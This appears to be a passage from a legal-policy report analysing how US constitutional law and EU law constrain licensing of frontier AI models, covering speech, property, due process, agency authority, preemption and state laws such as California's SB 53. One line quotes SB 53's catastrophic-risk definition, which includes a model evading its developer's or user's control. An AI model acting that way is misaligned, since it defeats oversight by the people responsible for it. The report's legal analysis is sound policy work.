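A better argument for developers starts from *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court treated a social media company's choices about which posts to show as a form of editing. *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence* (Barthold, 2026) argues that AI companies make similar choices when they select training data, set a model's objectives and design its guardrails. *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (Paradis, 2024) also invokes *Moody*. The argument would be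 strong against a law that told developers which opinions a model may express, but it is weaker against a limit on publishing weights, because the developer could still make the same choices for a model on its own servers.

Mark and Scher's prediction about weights seems right, but no appeals court has ruled on it. Their paper came out of a project at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to halt dangerous AI development. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark, 2025), the institute's summary, calls the analysis a starting point and says it lies outside the supervising team's expertise. Mark and Scher advise legislators to draft laws as if the First Amendment did apply.

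### What a model writes

Even a law about weights may depend on outputs, since regulators usually judge a model by testing what it writes. The legal scholar Peter Salib argues in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* that outputs are nobody's protected speech. He reasons that AI systems have no constitutional rights, and that although their developers do, a model's answers are no more the developers' speech than a child's remarks are the parents', because developers build models to say almost anything and can't predict the answer to a new prompt. In his view, users don't speak through the model either, since they ask it for something they haven't already thought of. Nor does the company speak through it, because a company's speech rights derive from those of the people in it, and none of them is speaking.

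Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson take the opposite view in a short essay. As Salib summarises it, they think a model's output is, in many common cases, the speech of its creators. Developers do train their models to give some answers and refuse to give others, which looks like a decision about what to say. Salib replies that this training gives only general guidance and does not determine particular answers. Mark and Scher take a middle position, in which a person who uses a model to write something is speaking through a tool, even if the tool partly garbles the message.

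Volokh's other argument does not require a speaker with rights. The Supreme Court has protected Americans' access to foreign propaganda because of its value to recipients, and he thinks the same reasoning applies to AI. Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison (2025), in *Intentionally Unintentional*, reject this argument too. In their view, a model has no intentions, so its output is not speech and users have no right to receive it. Salib accepts that listeners have an interest but thinks the government can override it for a "legitimate" and "bona fide" reason. If the output is instead a tool for producing speech, he would apply intermediate scrutiny. His lower standard resembles the one in *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972), where the government had refused to let a Belgian Marxist enter the country. Judges defer to the government more on immigration than on almost anything else, and they may be less willing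 to defer on what Americans read at home.

Courts have so far avoided deciding whether the First Amendment protects AI output. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida ruled in a suit against Character Technologies, a chatbot company, by the mother of a teenage boy who had killed himself. According to Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot*, the judge let the company invoke its users' right to receive speech, but declined at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. The parties later settled (Lyons 2026, *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*). Also in May 2025, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in a defamation suit by a radio host, Mark Walters. *The Listener's First Amendment* notes that the court never reached the constitutional question, although it applied a standard that the First Amendment requires in defamation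 cases.

More rulings are likely, because ordering a company to pay damages for speech also restricts speech. *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?*, by the American free-speech group FIRE, cites a count of nearly 100 liability cases against AI developers. It compares them with *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*, in which the Ninth Circuit refused to hold a publisher liable after two people relied on its mushroom guide and needed liver transplants. In October, Capriel (2026), *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*, reported that OpenAI had raised a First Amendment defence in a suit by a widow who says ChatGPT helped a man plan the shooting that killed her husband.

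The mushroom comparison works best for a chatbot that answers questions. An AI agent that breaks into a server is acting, even though it does so by producing text. A federal appeals court drew a similar line in 2000 when it declined to treat the signals from a piece of trading software as protected speech. Buyers were supposed to follow those signals mechanically.

### Prior restraint and the "born secret" rule

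A *prior restraint* is a government ban on speech before publication. American courts dislike it more than punishment afterwards because it keeps the public from ever hearing or reading the speech. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court struck down a state law that let judges close newspapers they found malicious and scandalous. The Court held that the main purpose of press freedom is to prevent prior restraints, but it allowed for rare exceptions, such as a ban on publishing the sailing dates of troopships in wartime.

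The government lost under the same presumption in 1971, when it tried to stop the *New York Times* from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that the government had to show that publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage to our Nation or its people". Mark and Scher treat this as the governing test. It comes from a concurring opinion that only one other justice joined, but lower courts have relied on it.

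In *United States v. Progressive* (1979), a district judge in Wisconsin blocked *The Progressive*, a small magazine, from printing an article explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. The Atomic Energy Act makes information about the design of nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produces it, without any official having to classify it. This "born secret" rule applies even to a private citizen who has never seen a government document. The judge reasoned that free speech would not survive a nuclear war. While the magazine's appeal was pending, a newspaper published a letter containing much of the same information, and the government dropped the case. No higher court has decided whether the rule is constitutional.

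Licensing systems are also prior restraints, but courts permit them if the procedure is fair. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court held that a censor must decide quickly, go to court to uphold a refusal and bear the burden of proof there, and that the court must rule promptly. In other cases, the Court has required clear criteria for granting a licence. It does not require the *Freedman* procedure for permits that have nothing to do with content, such as those for large gatherings in a park.

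A law that classified AI research would therefore be much harder to defend than one that licensed the release of models. A research paper is plainly speech, but model weights may not be. Officials would classify the paper because of its ideas, so they could not claim that the restriction was unrelated to content. The author would also face a flat prohibition, with no tests to pass to get permission to publish. The government would probably have to meet something like Stewart's standard for each paper.

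Mark and Scher doubt that it could. Judges in 1979 knew what a hydrogen bomb does, but when Mark and Scher wrote in 2025, nobody had seen AI cause comparable destruction. Even after the Hugging Face intrusion, the government would still have to connect a catastrophe to a particular publication, and a paper on cheaper training methods contributes to thousands of projects, most of them harmless. Enforcement is also awkward because a public trial over leaked secrets can reveal more of them. The government has more freedom with research it pays for, because it can make secrecy a condition of the contract.

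### Property

The Fifth Amendment forbids the government from taking private property for public use without "just compensation". A company that wins a takings claim usually gets money, and the law stays in force. For AI developers, the property at stake is mostly trade secrets. Musser (2026) explains in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* that model weights lack the human author that copyright requires, and that much of what makes a model good is too diffuse to patent. A trade secret stops being property once the public knows it, so a law that forces disclosure can destroy the whole asset.

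In the leading case, *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property, and that the Environmental Protection Agency could owe compensation for using a pesticide company's data to approve competitors' products after a statute had promised secrecy. Courts may automatically treat a regulation as a taking if it eliminates all of a property's economic value. Otherwise they weigh how much value the owner lost, whether the owner had reasonably invested expecting to keep the property, and what kind of government action caused the loss. A court has struck down an entire statute for taking trade secrets only once, in *Philip Morris v. Reilly*, which concerned a Massachusetts law that made tobacco companies reveal their ingredients. The First Circuit's two-judge majority disagreed about which of these tests the law had failed.

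xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has tried the argument against a California law, AB 2013, which requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. On 4 March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law. MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) quotes him as seeing "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits", but a possibility is not the likelihood that xAI needed for an injunction. On the property claim, he found success unlikely on the complaint as xAI had written it, according to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026). xAI had not shown that such general disclosures threatened any trade secret, and OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted theirs. The company has appealed.

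xAI also claims that the law forces it to speak. Courts usually let governments require factual, uncontroversial disclosures under a lenient test from a 1985 case on lawyers' advertising, *Zauderer*. xAI wants to confine that test to advertising or to rules against deceiving consumers. If it succeeded, many other AI transparency laws would be in doubt, as would disclosure rules in finance and public health, according to Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*.

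A ban on release is usually less vulnerable to a property claim than forced disclosure. When Kansas banned alcohol, a brewer named Mugler lost most of the value of his brewery, and in 1887 the Supreme Court held that the state owed him nothing. In *Andrus v. Allard* (1979), the Court upheld a ban on selling eagle feathers that traders had acquired lawfully, partly because the traders could still keep the feathers and charge people to see them. A developer that may not release a model can still keep it and use it internally. If officials confiscated the weights, the company would have a much better claim.

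### Due process

The government must also follow a fair procedure before it deprives anyone of property, which normally means giving notice and a hearing before an impartial decision-maker. In a licensing system, it can be difficult to determine when a developer has property at stake. In *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972), a state university declined, without giving reasons, to renew a lecturer's one-year contract. The Supreme Court held that he had no right to a hearing because his hope of renewal was not "a legitimate claim of entitlement".

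Under *Roth*, a company does not acquire a right to a licence just by spending heavily on preparations to train a model. Once it holds a licence, it does have an interest that the government must respect. In *Bell v. Burson* (1971), for example, the Court held that Georgia could not suspend an uninsured driver's licence after an accident without first considering whether he might be at fault. An applicant that meets every condition for a licence can plausibly claim an entitlement even before receiving one if the statute says that the agency *shall* approve such applicants, but probably not if it says that the agency *may* approve them.

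How much procedure a company gets depends on three things: the importance of its interest, the risk of a mistake under the existing procedure, and the burden that more procedure would put on the government. In an emergency, the government can act first and hold the hearing afterwards. The Supreme Court accepted this in 1908, in a case about Chicago's seizure of spoiled food from a cold store. Mark and Scher expect courts to apply the same reasoning to a model that poses an imminent danger.

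Developers could also claim unequal treatment. In *Village of Willowbrook v. Olech* (2000), the Court let a homeowner pursue her claim that a village had irrationally singled her out by demanding a 33-foot strip of land in return for a water connection when it had asked other owners for 15 feet. An order against one AI company, such as the export-control letter to Anthropic in June 2026, is more open to this kind of claim than a general rule, but the government needs only a rational reason for treating the company differently.

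### Freedom to conduct a business in the EU

Article 16 of the Charter of Fundamental Rights of the European Union protects commercial activity more directly by recognising the freedom to conduct a business. A developer can invoke it without first showing that its model is speech. The Charter applies to EU institutions and to member states when they implement EU law. Under Article 52, any limit on the freedom must have a basis in law, leave the essence of the right intact and be proportionate. A proportionate limit helps to achieve a legitimate aim, goes no further than necessary and does not impose a burden out of proportion to its benefit.

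Article 16 applies more widely than the American speech right but gives weaker protection. In *Sky Österreich* (2013) the EU's Court of Justice upheld a law requiring a broadcaster with exclusive football rights to let others show short extracts for no more than the cost of access, saying that public authorities may interfere with business freedom in many ways. Companies sometimes win, as in *AGET Iraklis* (2016), where a cement maker challenged a Greek law that let officials block mass redundancies. The court accepted in principle that a state could require approval, but rejected this system, partly because its criteria were so vague that employers could not tell when officials would refuse.

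A developer in the EU could also rely on the Charter's rights to property, free expression and scientific freedom. Judges would still ask whether a restriction was proportionate, but they would usually scrutinize restrictions on research or political speech more closely than restrictions on trade. An American court first has to decide which legal category the restriction falls into, and that decision often determines the outcome.

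### A licence to publish weights

Suppose Congress forbade anyone to publish the weights of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations unless a new agency had granted a licence. The agency must refuse if the model would give substantial help to someone making a biological or chemical weapon. A company spends $800 million training such a model, applies for a licence and is turned down. (Because Congress created the requirement itself, the company would get little from the major questions doctrine, which stops agencies from claiming great powers under vague statutes.)

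The company first has to persuade a court that weights are speech. If it fails, the law needs only a rational basis and will almost certainly survive. If it succeeds, the court asks whether the law depends on content. The threshold doesn't depend on content, since it counts operations, but the ground for refusal might, because the agency tests the model by reading its answers. The government's best reply is that it is regulating what the model enables people to do, an argument that worked in *Corley*. Congress could strengthen that argument by having the agency measure whether novices complete more steps of a dangerous task with the model than without it. A list of forbidden topics would weaken the argument, and a further ground for refusal such as "misinformation" would probably defeat it.

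Under intermediate scrutiny, the government's case is stronger because the company can still publish its research and offer the model as a hosted service. A law that also banned hosted access would lose this advantage. Courts applying intermediate scrutiny also accept some prediction of harm. In January 2025, the Supreme Court deferred heavily to the government's national security forecasts when it upheld the law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned in the United States.

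Strict scrutiny would be harder for the government to satisfy, but it might still win. Mark and Scher rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let the government stop an American group from teaching peaceful dispute resolution to two designated terrorist organisations, without proof that either was about to attack the United States. Preventing biological attacks is an equally compelling aim. The compute threshold is the weak point, since it delays harmless large models and misses dangerous small ones. Congress could let the agency exempt large models that pass a short screening test and cover smaller ones that fail it. The agency should also have to consider what is already available, because blocking a model achieves little if anyone can download an equally capable foreign one. In *Progressive*, the government dropped its case after similar information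 was published elsewhere.

The procedure matters just as much. A law that let an agency delay a decision indefinitely would violate *Freedman*. If the agency instead had 60 days to decide and 10 more to ask a court to confirm a refusal, and the court had to rule within another 60, the company would wait at most 130 days. The government would also have to prove its case. Treating an official's silence as approval, as some licensing laws do, would be reckless here because nobody can recall published weights. A short automatic extension, with a judge's permission, would be safer.

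The property claim would probably fail. If the company valued the model at $3.4 billion with the right to publish and $3 billion without it, the refusal would reduce the model's value by about 12%, far from a total loss. The company also could not easily claim a loss of secrecy for weights that it wanted to give away. It would have a better case if the law applied to models it had trained before Congress acted, or if the agency published confidential details from its application. Congress could avoid both problems by covering only future training runs and protecting trade secrets in the application. It could also require disputes about compensation to go to arbitration first, an arrangement the Supreme Court accepted in *Monsanto*.

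To provide due process, the agency should give a developer written reasons for a refusal and a chance to answer them before the refusal becomes final. Mark and Scher suggest licences that expire, so that developers do not acquire a permanent entitlement. Expiring licences work for hosted models but not for published weights, so the agency has to finish checking a model before it approves the release of its weights.

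If the EU passed the same law, judges applying the Charter would consider many of the same details. The test with novices would help answer the objection to vague criteria in *AGET Iraklis*. The company would argue that a less restrictive measure, such as removing the dangerous knowledge before publication, was enough. The EU would need evidence that such a measure did not work or that users could easily undo it. A flat ban on publishing any model above the threshold, with no chance to show that a particular one was safe, would be much harder to defend as necessary.

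## Which part of government may impose limits

A court can strike down a limit on AI developers that violates none of their rights if the wrong part of government imposed it. In the United States, Congress makes federal law, the president and the agencies carry it out, and the states keep a general power to protect their residents. A company can therefore challenge a licence requirement by arguing that whoever created it lacked the authority to do so. This argument is often easier to win than a free-speech claim, since the judge doesn't have to decide whether model weights are speech.

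### Reading old statutes to cover AI

Congress has never passed a law requiring a licence to train or release an AI model. An agency that wanted to impose one would have to rely on an existing law, and Mark and Scher expect courts to reject the attempt. The main obstacle is the *major questions doctrine*, the rule that an agency needs clear authority from Congress for decisions of great economic or political importance.

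The leading case is *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). The Clean Air Act lets the Environmental Protection Agency set limits for power plants based on the "best system of emission reduction". The agency read this phrase as allowing it to shift the country's electricity supply away from coal. The Supreme Court accepted that the phrase could mean this, but did not believe Congress would have settled so large a question in such vague words. The Court used similar reasoning to block a vaccination rule covering 84 million people and the cancellation of $430 billion in student debt.

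An agency that overestimates its authority can lose years. In 1996 the Food and Drug Administration claimed power over cigarettes under a 1938 statute on drugs and medical devices. The Supreme Court rejected the claim in 2000, and Congress did not give the agency that power until 2009.

In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, the Supreme Court applied the same caution to the president. Donald Trump had imposed tariffs under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA), which lets a president act against an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad after declaring an emergency. The Act lists nine actions a president may take on imports and other foreign dealings, including to "regulate" or "prohibit" them. On 20 February 2026 the Court held, six to three, that none of the nine includes the power to tax.

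Only three of the six justices in the majority relied on the major questions doctrine. The other three thought an ordinary reading of the text was enough, so the part of the opinion applying the doctrine is not binding. It is still a good guide to how a challenge to an AI rule might go. Chief Justice Roberts observed that when Congress delegates power over tariffs, it uses words such as "duty" and sets limits, for example a maximum of 15% for 150 days. He also noted that no president had used IEEPA for tariffs in half a century, and that the economic stakes were larger than in any earlier case of this kind.

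If the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) used its power over "unfair or deceptive" business practices to require a licence for training large models, a court would almost certainly strike the requirement down. That power comes from a 1938 amendment that does not mention licences, whereas Congress plainly required them for nuclear reactors. The FTC has never used the power this way, and the requirement would control entry to one of the country's most valuable industries. The size of the power claimed would matter more than the novelty of AI. The FTC could still bring its ordinary cases against companies that deceive their customers.

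The tariff ruling leaves the government some ability to restrict models under IEEPA. The Act lists the power to prohibit, so an order forbidding a foreign customer to acquire a model would have a firmer basis in the text than a tariff did. However, the Act covers only property in which a foreign country or national has an interest, which makes it a poor basis for a general rule on domestic releases.

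Calling AI an emergency would not avoid the major questions doctrine either, at least for the three justices who relied on it. They wrote that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies", quoting a 1952 opinion. The doctrine may not apply to foreign affairs, which the three dissenters would have exempted. Roberts rejected that exemption for tariffs but left the question open for other powers.

### How much Congress can hand over

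A new statute would solve the problem of authority, but Congress would still have to decide how much to leave to an agency. The Constitution gives legislative power to Congress, so a statute that delegates power must contain an "intelligible principle" to guide whoever receives it. Courts apply this test leniently, and the Supreme Court last struck down statutes for delegating too much in 1935.

The Court kept to the lenient test in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). Phone companies pay into a fund that subsidises service for poor and rural customers, and the statute requires the Federal Communications Commission to collect a "sufficient" amount but sets no maximum. Six justices upheld the scheme because the statute described whom the fund should help and with what services. They also allowed the commission to rely on a private company's calculations, since the commission made the final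 decisions. The three dissenters would have required more from Congress.

The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a draft bill by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, contains a standard that would probably pass this test. The bill defines risk mitigation as acceptable if it ensures that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of both. Licensed private auditors would assess whether a developer meets this standard. Congress could instead tell an agency to apply it when granting or refusing licences.

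The standard would be much harder to apply than to defend in court. Suppose a model offers $5 billion in benefits and might cause $1 trillion in damage. If the chance of that damage is 1 in 10,000, the expected loss is $100 million and the agency should approve the model. If it is 1 in 100, the expected loss is $10 billion and the agency should refuse. Nobody can yet measure such a probability well enough to tell these cases apart, so officials could justify either decision.

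The Supreme Court's ruling in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024) also affects how Congress should write its definitions. For forty years, courts had accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear statute. The Court ended this practice and told judges to decide for themselves what a statute means. If Congress required a licence for "frontier models" without defining the term, a judge would have the final say on which models need one.

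Congress can still give an agency discretion if it does so explicitly, for example by covering models "as the agency defines by regulation". Obernolte and Trahan's draft instead sets a numerical threshold, covering models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. This definition would leave judges little to interpret, but an agency could not extend it to dangerous models trained with less computation.

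Mark and Scher consider slow procedure the largest obstacle to a licensing system. Agencies normally have to publish a proposed rule, invite comments and respond to them before the rule takes effect, and lawsuits often follow. By then the rule may describe models that developers have already replaced. Congress could let the licensing agency issue temporary rules at once and take comments afterwards. It could also act before a disaster happens. Mark and Scher point out that Congress created the Federal Aviation Administration only after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956.

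### Can a licensing body be independent of the president?

A president who can dismiss licensing officials can press them to favour an ally or punish a critic. Congress used to guard against this by creating commissions whose members the president could remove only for a good reason, such as neglect of duty. The Supreme Court approved that arrangement for the Federal Trade Commission in *Humphrey's Executor* (1935).

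On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor* by six votes to three. Trump had fired Rebecca Slaughter, an FTC commissioner, without claiming that she had done anything wrong. The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, so the president must be able to remove anyone who uses it on his behalf. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), a legal summary for members of Congress, the acts the majority counted as executive included writing binding regulations, deciding cases within an agency and suing in federal court. An AI licensing commission would need at least some of these powers, so Congress almost certainly can no longer protect the commissioners from dismissal.

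The same day, the Court voted five to four in *Trump v. Cook* to uphold the rule that a president needs cause to remove a Federal Reserve governor. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) notes that the majority relied on a tradition of independent central banking older than the Constitution. AI licensing has no such tradition. Congress could try to have the Federal Reserve license AI models, but that work is far removed from monetary policy, and the dissenters in *Slaughter* were already asking how closely the bank must resemble its predecessors to keep this protection.

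The Court also did not decide how far Congress may protect lower-ranking officials from being fired. The director of the AI centre in Obernolte and Trahan's draft would be one such official, appointed by the secretary of commerce and working under the secretary rather than directly under the president. Protecting the director would do little good if the secretary could overrule the director's decisions, since the president can fire the secretary.

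Congress can still make it harder for a president to control a commission's decisions. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a minimum number of members to be present, or more than a simple majority to act. On a five-member commission where the president's party holds three seats, a four-vote rule would require at least one vote from the other party.

A four-vote rule would offer limited protection, because after *Slaughter* the president can fire the opposition members and leave their seats empty. The FTC has five seats by law, but in July 2026 it approved a proposal on state AI laws by two votes to none. The effect of empty seats depends on which decision needs four votes. If granting a licence does, a commission with two members can't approve anything, so the president can halt every release by firing members. If refusing a licence does, and applications otherwise succeed,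 the same firings let every model through. Requiring four votes to grant a licence is safer for model weights, because nobody can recall them once they are released, but the delays could violate the rules on prior restraint if courts treat weights as speech.

Judges offer a stronger protection because the president can't remove them. Congress could write firm criteria for refusing a licence, require the commission to publish its reasons, and let applicants challenge a refusal in court. A challenge to a licence that the commission should have refused is harder to arrange, since a person who sues in federal court must normally show a concrete injury. States could also set up their own licensing bodies. *Slaughter* concerns only the federal executive, so a state may protect its commissioners from removal by its governor if its constitution allows.

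### Fines and the right to a jury

The Seventh Amendment preserves the right to a jury in federal civil cases of the kind that English common-law courts used to hear. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court applied this right to fines. The Securities and Exchange Commission had accused George Jarkesy, a hedge-fund manager, of misleading investors, tried him before its own administrative judge, and imposed a $300,000 penalty. The Court held 6–3 that he was entitled to a jury because the penalty was a punishment and the charge closely resembled fraud, which common-law juries had always decided.

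*Jarkesy* does not require a jury for every fine. In *Atlas Roofing* (1977), the Court let a federal agency penalise employers for unsafe workplaces without a jury, because Congress had created safety duties that did not exist in common law. The majority in *Jarkesy* distinguished that case without overruling it. If an AI developer gave the government false test results, a fine would resemble a penalty for fraud and would probably require a jury. A fine for breaking a technical rule on securing model weights would be closer to *Atlas Roofing*, but a court might still require a jury.

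Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Obernolte and Trahan's draft sets penalties of up to $1 million a day, so a 90-day violation could cost $90 million. The safest design is for the agency to sue in an ordinary federal court, where a jury would decide whether the company broke the law and, under a 1987 precedent, the judge could set the penalty. This would take longer, but a licensing system doesn't depend on quick fines. *Jarkesy* probably does not require a jury when an agency refuses a licence or orders a company to stop, because neither is a money penalty.

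### What states can do

States can regulate AI without a specific grant of power because each has a general authority, called the *police power*, to protect health, safety and welfare. Congress has only the powers the Constitution lists, but its power over interstate commerce easily covers AI developers. In *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), the Supreme Court let Congress ban marijuana that patients grew at home for their own use, because home growing could affect the national market. By the same reasoning, Congress could regulate a model that a company trains and uses only internally.

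Courts have also inferred from the Commerce Clause that states may not discriminate against businesses from other states or burden interstate trade far more than the local benefits justify. But in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a California ban on selling pork from the offspring of tightly confined pigs, although nearly all the affected farms were outside California. California could therefore probably set conditions for AI models that companies offer to Californians. It would have a much weaker case if it tried to stop a company from training a model in Texas that nobody in California could use.

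States would find it hard to regulate the publication of model weights because a file posted anywhere is available everywhere. A developer could not easily obey one state's ban while publishing in the other 49, so the ban would in effect apply nationally. Developers would argue that this places an excessive burden on interstate commerce. The state could reply that a dangerous release would also harm its own residents. That argument is strong if the danger is a biological weapon but weak if it is offensive text.

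### Federal action against state AI laws

Federal law overrides conflicting state law, which is called *preemption*. A federal statute can preempt state laws expressly, or courts can infer preemption from a conflict between state and federal law or from the breadth of federal regulation. Even broad preemption often leaves gaps. The federal government controls the radiation safety of nuclear power, yet in 1983 the Supreme Court upheld California's moratorium on new reactors because the state had justified it on economic grounds. Similarly, a state that could no longer regulate AI safety might still be able to limit how much electricity data centres use.

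The Trump administration has tried to limit state AI laws without a new statute. In Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, the president told the attorney general to create a task force whose "sole responsibility" would be to challenge state AI laws. He also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, has argued at each step that the president lacks the power to override state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

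EPIC is right that an executive order cannot repeal a state statute. The order instructs federal officials, who must then persuade a court that a state law violates the Constitution or conflicts with a law Congress has passed. The threat to withhold money is also open to challenge, because Congress controls federal spending and a president cannot add conditions that Congress never authorised.

On 1 July 2026 the FTC asked for comments on a policy statement under which federal regulation would override state laws like Colorado's AI Act where they conflict. The statement was still a proposal in late November. Even if the FTC adopts it, judges will not have to accept the agency's view of federal law, because *Loper Bright* requires them to interpret statutes themselves.

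The first major target was Colorado's 2024 statute against discrimination by AI systems in decisions about people, which did not limit which models a company could build. xAI sued to block it, and the Justice Department intervened (Pillsbury, 2026). Colorado replaced the statute before any court ruled on the suits. The new version, which Governor Jared Polis signed on 14 May 2026, mainly requires companies to give notice, and EPIC complained that it dropped important safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits were only part of the pressure, because Polis had expressed doubts when he signed the original and legislators had already postponed it once. At the end of November, it was still uncertain whether the Justice Department's task force or the FTC would obtain a court ruling on state AI laws before Congress acted.

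### The competing clauses in Congress

Congress could settle the matter by statute but has so far rejected the broadest proposals. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. An attempt to add preemption of state laws to the annual defence bill later that year also failed. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to preempt state laws that it considered too burdensome, according to AP's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026).

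Obernolte and Trahan's draft of June 2026 was narrower. For three years it would preempt state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but not laws on their use or deployment. The preempted laws would include AB 2013, the California law on training data that xAI is fighting. Since the draft defines deployment as making a model available to others, a state might still be able to restrict releases but not training. Developers would surely argue that a ban on releasing models trained in a certain way is a rule about development.

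The two representatives introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. It would stop states from placing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning outside audits, incident reporting and transparency about risks. On its face, it would not prevent a state from requiring a licence to release a model. It would also leave in place general laws, as well as rules for those who deploy or use AI.

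On 19 November, Trahan proposed changing the clause to a federal "floor", which would override weaker state laws and leave stricter ones in force. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported ten days later that she had not yet released the full text. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

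A federal floor would also produce disputes over which law is more protective. For example, federal law might require every large developer to report an incident within 72 hours, while a state requires reports within 24 hours but only from the three largest companies. Congress could avoid some of these disputes by comparing laws one duty at a time, or by letting companies comply with both.

Democrats will control both houses from January 2027, but their majorities are too small to override a veto. Lau and colleagues put them at at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. With every seat filled and every member voting, an override takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need up to 31 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans. Trump might well veto a bill that left the strictest state laws in force. Even without a veto, most bills need 60 votes in the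 Senate to end debate.

The industry argues for a single national rule on the grounds that companies can't follow fifty different ones. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. It estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue, but the estimate depends on the group's own assumptions about how quickly businesses would adopt AI.

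*AI Preemption and "Generally Applicable" Laws*, from the legal research institute LawAI, argues from history for moving more slowly, because the United States has never divided state and federal authority over an important new technology in one step. Towns first regulated electricity, states began to take over in 1907, and Congress took over regulation of interstate wholesale sales in 1935, after courts had struck down state rules. When Congress deregulated airlines in 1978, it barred state laws on "rates, routes, or services" but not on matters such as airport zoning and damaged luggage. LawAI accepts that frontier AI development is largely a federal matter, but wants Congress to preempt state law only on issues it has decided how to regulate.

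For dangerous capabilities, Congress should create a federal licence before it removes any state laws. Model weights cross state borders too easily for state limits to be enough, which is a good reason for a federal licence. But if Congress removed state laws first, no state could stop a release that no federal law restricted. Many preemption proposals exempt "generally applicable" state laws, which would only partly fill the gap. LawAI says the term should cover laws that don't single out AI, but expects courts to disagree about cases such as Tennessee's ELVIS Act. Legislators passed that act because of AI, though it bans unauthorised copying of a musician's voice by any technology.

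The legal risks depend on how Congress divides the work:

| Design | Main legal risk | How to reduce it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Congress legislates in detail | Low risk over authority, but a fixed compute threshold may miss dangerous models and fit its purpose too poorly if courts treat weights as speech | Let an agency adjust the threshold within stated limits |
| Congress delegates broadly to an agency | Moderate: companies may argue that the agency has exceeded its powers or that Congress gave it too little guidance; the president can dismiss its leaders | Name the power to license, state the grounds for refusal, require votes from both parties and seek fines in court |
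| Congress leaves limits to the states | High for rules on training elsewhere or on publishing weights, because of the Commerce Clause; a later federal law could also preempt them | Tie each rule to models offered in the state and to harm there |

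## Laws that impose duties but leave release to the company

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the dangers of frontier models. These laws require the largest developers to publish a safety plan, follow it and report certain dangers to the state, but no company has to ask permission before it trains or releases a model. The European Union's AI Act also leaves the decision to release with the company, but the European Commission, the EU's executive, can intervene afterwards.

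| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: SB 315 | EU: AI Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Registration in January 2027, plan and audit in January 2028 | Duties in August 2025, enforcement in August 2026 |
| Who is covered | Developers above 10^26 training operations; most duties need revenue over $500 million | Same | Same | Providers of "systemic risk" models on the EU market |
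| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Internal use | Regular confidential summaries of risk | Same | Same | Partly covered |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Power to stop a release | None | None | None | None beforehand; the Commission can later request withdrawal |

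### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. The final text, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning. Most duties apply only to "large" developers, who, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

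The law concerns *catastrophic risk*, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human supervision; or evading the control of its developer or user.

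A large developer must publish a plan, which the law calls a *frontier AI framework*. The plan describes how the company tests for catastrophic risk, which results it treats as dangerous, how it responds to them and how it protects unreleased weights from theft. When the company releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and say to what extent outside evaluators took part. It may publish this information on the day of release, so outsiders may have no time to object beforehand.

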